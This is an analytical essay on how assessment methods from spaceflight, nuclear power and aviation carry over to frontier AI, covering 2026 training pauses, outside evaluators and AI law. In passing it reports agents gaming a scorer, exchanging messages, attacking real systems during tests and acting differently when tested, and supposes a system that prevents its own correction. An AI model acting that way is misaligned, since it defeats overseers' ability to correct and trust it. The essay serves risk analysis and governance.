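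The procedure begins with a written safety argument, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. The argument must explain how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer this report. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review both documents, and any one of them can veto the training run.

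The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new sandbox vulnerability. The automatic pause most directly addresses what happened in July, when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but the tests continued.

These checks differ in how far they depend on the people who want the run to go ahead:

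| Check | Who carries it out | Independent of the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety argument | The training team | No |
| Dissenting report | Another team member | Partly, since the author may answer to the same managers |
| Veto by the head of research | An executive responsible for the run | No |
| Veto by the chief scientist | The executive who leads research as a whole | Not clearly |
| Veto by the head of safety | An executive outside the run | Yes, but not of the company |
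| Automatic pause | Software | Yes, for alarms the monitors raise |
| Access to the safety argument | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, but not of the company |

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier set of OpenAI rules, argues that giving each group of reviewers a veto would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could only advise. That is true if Boisjoly had held the veto. But Lund was the head of engineering, and he voted to launch when asked to think like a manager, even though NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval. OpenAI gives its vetoes to people of Lund's rank. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that OpenAI's guidelines also hold the leaders of a training run accountable in their performance reviews for its safety argument and any incident. This gives them an incentive to put safety first, but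 how much it helps depends on whether the same reviews reward them more for finishing on time.

Employees must also feel safe writing a dissenting report. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said in an essay that October that the company moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as one about culture, not a missing rule. Days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs and warn that colleagues can no longer tell what conduct might get them fired. OpenAI responded that the dismissals concerned sensitive information and "were not about safety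 concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right about the three cases, employees who are unsure of the rules may keep their objections to themselves.

### From release to training

Until 2026, companies' safety policies mostly concerned the decision to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, the earliest in 2023. Some companies also promised to halt development at a given level of capability, but none had yet had to keep that promise.

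OpenAI was the first to do so. In the summer of 2026, it judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" risk in hacking, the level at which its policy required it to pause development. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety, and that it denied that it was reacting only to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

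OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned run would stay on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many research jobs involving Astra also had to wait for tighter security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models on the same day the press reported the new guidelines, according to 杨.

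In February, Anthropic had softened an earlier commitment to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September it too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning.

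On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so this decision comes before there is a model to test. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would use the time for security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, which puts a decision point at the start of internal deployment.

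The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other developers have not stopped. The delay therefore gives the world very little extra time. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic has much better security in January than it had in November, but outsiders can judge that only if the company says what it set out to fix and whether it succeeded.

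Deciding earlier whether to proceed can prevent harm during training and internal use, but the company has less evidence. Before training starts, it has to predict what the model will be able to do because there is no finished model to test.

All these pauses were voluntary, and the company that began each one also decided when it ended. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on common limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. According to the summary, OpenAI has not specified where the limits should be or how a company would pass the safety check. Common limits would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone, but they would not help if each company still judged its own safeguards, which is why the companies have also begun to admit outside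 assessors.

### Outside assessors

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its earlier risk reports, roughly the same access as an employee. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

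METR's six researchers have company laptops, desks, and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them, which it had when METR reviewed its August report. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

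Access of this kind can expose a difference between what a company believes and what it tells the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "about 2" would have been more informative, especially as Anthropic's policy has a warning threshold at 2.

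OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. In November, the company signed agreements with four organisations, each for a particular task:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
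- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two also plan a further test of the company's monitors.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule would make it hard to publish a warning like Boisjoly's,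 based on what an engineer has noticed but cannot prove.

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. METR disclosed these ties, but Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ones might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's October terms, published a month after this criticism, addressed the fear that the company could suppress a report, but not the objection that METR lacks authority. A bank examiner who finds a serious problem reports to a regulator that can compel the bank to act. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can then do as it likes or end the arrangement.

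Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of OpenAI's hacking test, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could show to be false. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. An assessor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure, but Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military aircraft did just that while the argument for safety went unexamined. Cotra's point is a reason to require companies to state testable claims, which assessors with full access could then check.

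### What the law requires before use

The European Union's AI Act requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to set out in advance which risks they would accept, and to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it stays within those limits. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and in most cases have independent evaluators test the model. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

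California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Officials do not review models before they go into use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design, arguing that fixed rules could soon be out of date and that the companies' disclosures would give lawmakers evidence for better ones. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

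The two laws only partly cover internal deployment. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its own older policy goes beyond what the law requires. The commitment that led to the August pause came from that policy.

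Disclosure also works only if someone in government can check it. The small federal centre that tests new AI models has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and reports to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, mentions that members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August.

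Britain has a stronger testing body in AISI, but no law that lets it hold back a model's release. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the government wants the international principles to come first.

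A nuclear licence works the other way round:

| | Before use | Can an official refuse permission? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Company assesses the risk and reports to the AI Office | No | Commission can fine, restrict or withdraw |
| California's SB 53 | Company publishes its framework and a report on the model | No | State can seek penalties |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | No | No powers specific to frontier models |
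| US reactor licence | Regulator reviews the applicant's safety analysis | Yes | Regulator can order a shutdown |

Nobody may run a power reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant submits a detailed safety analysis, the agency's engineers question it, and a separate committee of experts reviews the most important applications. The NRC denies the application if the applicant does not supply enough evidence. In January 2022, it denied Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the systems that would prevent them. The NRC did not have to show that the reactor was dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to show that launching Challenger was unsafe.

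The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. Like METR's team at Anthropic, they have a desk on the site and access to its staff, but they work for the agency that issued the licence. When the NRC learned in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room, it ordered the plant to shut down, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

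## When methods from spaceflight and nuclear power carry over to AI

NRC engineers can question a reactor application because they know what the plant is for, what each pump does and how often similar pumps have failed. Developers of frontier models can give reviewers little comparable information about their models. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the older industries' methods is still worth adopting.

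### Ten techniques out of a hundred

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked through standards and guidelines from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and recommended ten to AI companies. They argued that reviewing good practice in other fields is an easy step that nobody should skip.

They left out most techniques for checking hardware because they expected broken hardware to play little part in an AI catastrophe. They also thought fault trees and event trees were too simple to use alone, because these diagrams reduce a mix of technical, commercial and political causes to a linear series of yes-or-no events. The ten techniques they chose include STPA, bow-ties and several ways to organise human judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give forecasts anonymously, compare their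 reasons and revise their forecasts.

One of the simplest methods is the fishbone diagram, in which analysts start from an unwanted event and repeatedly ask how it could happen. Koessler and Schuett suggested drawing one before testing a model and asking, for example, whether there would be times when nobody was checking what the model was doing. Asking that question would have drawn attention to the lack of live monitoring in AISI's test of Mythos 5 three years later, though AISI might still have accepted the risk.

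Koessler and Schuett say that borrowed techniques are not enough and that companies must also test models for dangerous abilities. They would reconsider the hardware techniques if companies began using one AI system to restrain another. Companies now do this with AI monitors, so hardware techniques such as fault trees are worth reconsidering, at least for the barriers around a model.

### A model without a stated use

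A few months earlier, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf had argued against such borrowing in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Aviation regulators certify a particular design against the requirements for its type, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its safety until someone says what it is for.

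Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For an AI model, the description would cover the application, the users and the ways they reach the model. Assessors would repeat their work for each intended use. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, also hold that every safety case should describe where the system will operate.

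Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to weapons and intelligence. A good score on general puzzles does not show that a model can safely help select targets. They also criticize developers for promising to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number that anyone could check.

This is convincing for a hospital or an army that wants to use a model for a particular job. It is less convincing for catastrophic misuse, because an assessor can start from the harm instead of the use. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, testers need to know the steps in making one, but they don't need a list of the model's other uses. Declaring a domain also doesn't stop criminals from using the model outside it.

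Khlaaf and West treated the danger of models doing harm on their own as speculative. Models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, before anyone had used them for their intended purpose. Khlaaf's approach could still have helped, because testing a model is also a way of using it, and testers can write down and check the limits of that use.

Both sides doubt that part-by-part hardware methods suit AI models, and both recommend STPA. They differ mainly over whether a company can usefully assess a model before knowing how it will be used.

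### The first attempt that matters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, with launching space probes and running nuclear reactors. Engineers cannot reach a probe to repair it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a bad enough mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to fix it, so the first attempt that could kill everyone has to succeed.

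*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives two examples from Mars missions. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software from Earth, so engineers could correct mistakes. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on the planet, a battery update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced a leak lasting that long in zero gravity.

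Yudkowsky agrees with critics who reply that developers can learn from weaker models, but he doesn't think they can learn enough. An AI that could not overpower anyone has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how it would act if it could, just as a person's honesty with ten dollars is little evidence of what they would do with a billion.

In the comments on the essay, one reader collected earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Sam Marks, for example, had argued that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. Another reader wrote that the real dispute is about *how much* carries over from weak models to strong ones, and that stories about probes cannot settle this.

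That seems right. Nobody can try again after extinction, so the argument depends on whether a failure would cause extinction and whether people would learn too little from weaker models. The incidents of 2026 support Marks on the second point, because models attacked real systems clumsily enough for people to notice. They also partly support Yudkowsky, because OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in May, yet the tests continued into July.

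Chernobyl is a weaker example than the probes. Yudkowsky notes that Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the reactor would not explode. One reader replied that at least two people had already calculated, in classified reports, how it could. The reader said the repair seemed too expensive, so the manuals forbade operators from putting the reactor in the dangerous state, although the control room did not display the value they needed to watch. If this account is correct, the accident had more to do with missing feedback, which STPA is designed to find, than with an unforeseeable first failure.

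### Managing AI in use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to manage AI much as they have managed earlier technologies. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI accidents with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build power reactors as they did weapons, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country where it happens.

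They would put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and secure browsers than on the model's refusals. They expect the same defences to limit a misaligned AI. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paper clips when asked to get them quickly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

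A wary maintainer and ordinary security monitoring, both outside defences, worked against Mythos 5 in July 2026. But the models tested that month had not first completed a series of harmless jobs to qualify for their access. Gradual promotion is also better at removing incompetent systems than deceptive ones, because a model that recognises a trial can behave well until the stakes rise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve, but AISI has since found that monitoring is getting harder.

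The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of that paper's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

Narayanan and Kapoor continue the argument in an essay announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). As Stephen Downes summarises it, they object that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, restrict people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government. Their own comparison with nuclear power weakens the first objection, because the NRC refuses reactor licences over accidents that have not happened,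 as part of normal government.

### What the methods take for granted

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods depend on different conditions. Six matter most:

| Condition | Methods that depend on it most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system has parts with known functions | FMEA, fault trees | Each row or branch starts from what a part should do |
| Comparable systems have a failure record | PRA | The trees need a probability for each event |
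| No intelligent opponent chooses the failures | PRA, statistics from repeated tests | Both treat the failure rate as a fact about the machine and its surroundings |
| The design stays fixed after assessment | Testing, safety cases, certification | The evidence describes one version |
| The intended use is bounded | HAZOP, safety cases, numerical risk thresholds | The assessor must know what should happen, where and how often |
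| People can contain and study a failure | Testing, accident investigation | Someone has to survive the failure and find its cause |

STPA depends less on these conditions than most methods do because it starts from losses and commands. Its users still have to know who controls what, which a redesign can change.

Khlaaf explains why known parts matter. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails at random, but a software fault, like the one in Mars Polar Lander, recurs whenever the same circumstances arise. Engineers cannot even work out a trained network's functions from its design, because they design the learning process but don't decide what the network learns.

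### How airliners earn trust

No manufacturer can test an airliner long enough to confirm the usual target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. John Downer, a sociologist, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that people can trust airliners anyway because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them for a very long time. Because a new airliner closely resembles the last one, its makers can draw on millions of hours of service and on every crash that investigators have explained. Tests and calculations mainly have to cover the differences. Downer thinks reactors lack this history because there are far fewer of them, their designs vary, and they have had few accidents to learn from.

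Concorde shows that a clean record means little without that experience. The supersonic airliner was unlike the rest of the world's fleet, and the type had made only about 80,000 flights when a Concorde crashed in 2000. That single accident changed its safety record from perfect to much worse than that of ordinary airliners.

Small changes can also be unsafe. Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of a trusted aircraft, but its new software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

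AI developers also compare new models with old ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers use "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with some baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with every release, small increases can add up unnoticed. After ten releases, each 20% riskier than the last, the risk would be about six times as high. A new airliner is compared with one that has flown for decades, whereas a model's predecessor may have been in use for only months. Heavy use gives developers plenty of evidence about common failures, but the next model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had.

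### When someone chooses the failure

A valve's chance of sticking does not depend on whether the leak detector is on, but an attacker might wait until it is off. Analysts often give each kind of attack a fixed probability. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that attackers look at the defences before choosing a target, so the probabilities change when the defences do.

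Suppose hackers send 80% of their attacks on a company's AI agent by email and 20% through shared documents, and half of all attacks succeed. The company can afford a strong filter that cuts success by email to 10%, or a weaker filter on both routes that cuts it to 30%. With these invented figures, the share of attacks that succeed is:

| Defence | Hackers keep their habits | Hackers switch to the easier route |
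|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Strong filter on email | 18% | 50% |
| Weaker filter on both | 30% | 30% |

An analyst who treats the 80% as fixed will recommend the email filter, which achieves nothing once the attackers switch methods. The analyst can still use numbers, but should calculate the risk from the attackers' best response. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide only while attackers are slow to adapt.

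Even without a human attacker, a failure rate measured in earlier tests may no longer hold once a new safeguard is added. OpenAI's agents were searching for any way to fool a scorer, so closing one gap might have led them to exploit another. A model that can tell when it is being tested could misbehave only where it expects nobody to look.

### Changing versions and unlimited use

A new model can make an assessment out of date even if nothing else changes, as happened with AISI's decision to allow internet access during tests.

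Numerical thresholds need a measure of use. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear guidance that treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. General-purpose models have no obvious unit as easy to count as a plant-year, and a low rate of harm per use can still mean many cases. If a model did serious harm once in a billion uses, and people used it a billion times a day, there would be about 365 cases a year.

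### Failures that people can study

A failure that harms no bystanders can still teach engineers little. Nobody was hurt when NASA lost Mars Observer, but investigators could identify only a probable cause. AI developers are better placed to find the cause of a failure because they usually have transcripts and can replay the situation with the same model, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

First, though, someone has to notice the failure and report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that companies may report too little. It mentions two other incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in, one from May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and one from June involving an Australian government health portal. An AI incident can stay hidden longer than an airline crash could. Australia's government did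 not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Four systems compared

The narrow product in this table is a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays for a doctor to check. The last column covers a hypothetical system that designs and trains its own successors with little human help.

| Condition | Crewed rocket | Narrow AI product | AI agent inside its developer | Self-improving system |
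|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with known functions | Yes | Around the network, not inside it | Tools, permissions and monitors only | Only barriers it cannot alter |
| Failure record | Good for many parts, poor for the whole | Good, from old X-rays and use | Short, and mostly from earlier models | None at the level that matters |
| No intelligent opponent | Yes, apart from sabotage | Mostly | No: hackers, and possibly the agent | No: possibly the system itself |
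| Fixed design | Yes, between certifications | Yes, if the maker freezes the version | For weeks or months | No |
| Bounded use | Yes | Yes, if hospitals respect the limits | Partly, through permissions | Only while people can enforce limits |
| Failure contained and studied | Yes, though the crew may die | Usually | So far, with delays | Perhaps for early failures |
| Methods that carry over | All | Testing on typical cases, safety case for the stated use | STPA, FMEA and fault trees for the barriers, tests by attackers | Limits set in advance, arguments from theory |

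Several of these entries depend on the developer's choices. A developer can keep an agent's version fixed for longer, give it fewer permissions and watch it live, which would move the third system closer to the second. Each step reduces speed or usefulness. A fixed design would remove the self-improving system's defining feature, so its developers would have to stop it at intervals and assess each version before it built the next.

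### Was early spaceflight so different?

People who favour using these methods for AI can reply that NASA also began with new designs and very little data. In the Mercury programme, the Atlas rocket failed on two of its five flights without a person on board before it carried John Glenn into orbit in February 1962. Based on that record alone, the chance of another failure was around two in five. Two of the Saturn V's engines shut down early on its second flight, and less than nine months later its third flight took astronauts to the Moon. If engineers could make reasonable decisions with so little data, perhaps AI differs from spaceflight only in degree.

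The reply is largely right about data, changing designs and the range of uses. NASA made up for its few flights by firing engines on test stands, allowing wide margins and giving Glenn's capsule an escape rocket. AI developers can likewise accept rough estimates and add barriers, and they can run far more trials than NASA could.

The reply is weaker for intelligent opponents and for containment. An AI system may perform better in a test because it recognises the test, which a rocket cannot do. A launch accident could kill the crew and people nearby, but NASA could investigate and build another rocket. Today's AI agents are an intermediate case, since they find ways around barriers but people have so far contained the damage. A system that could prevent people from correcting it would differ from a rocket in kind. Its developer might not notice when it gained that ability, because no event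 as obvious as lift-off would mark the change.

Spaceflight and AI also differ in who takes the risk. Khlaaf and West recount that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and one of the founders of risk analysis, held that in a democracy the expert's role ends with estimating a risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. Glenn volunteered knowing that Atlas rockets had exploded, but most of the people who would bear the risk from a self-improving AI have not been asked whether they accept it.
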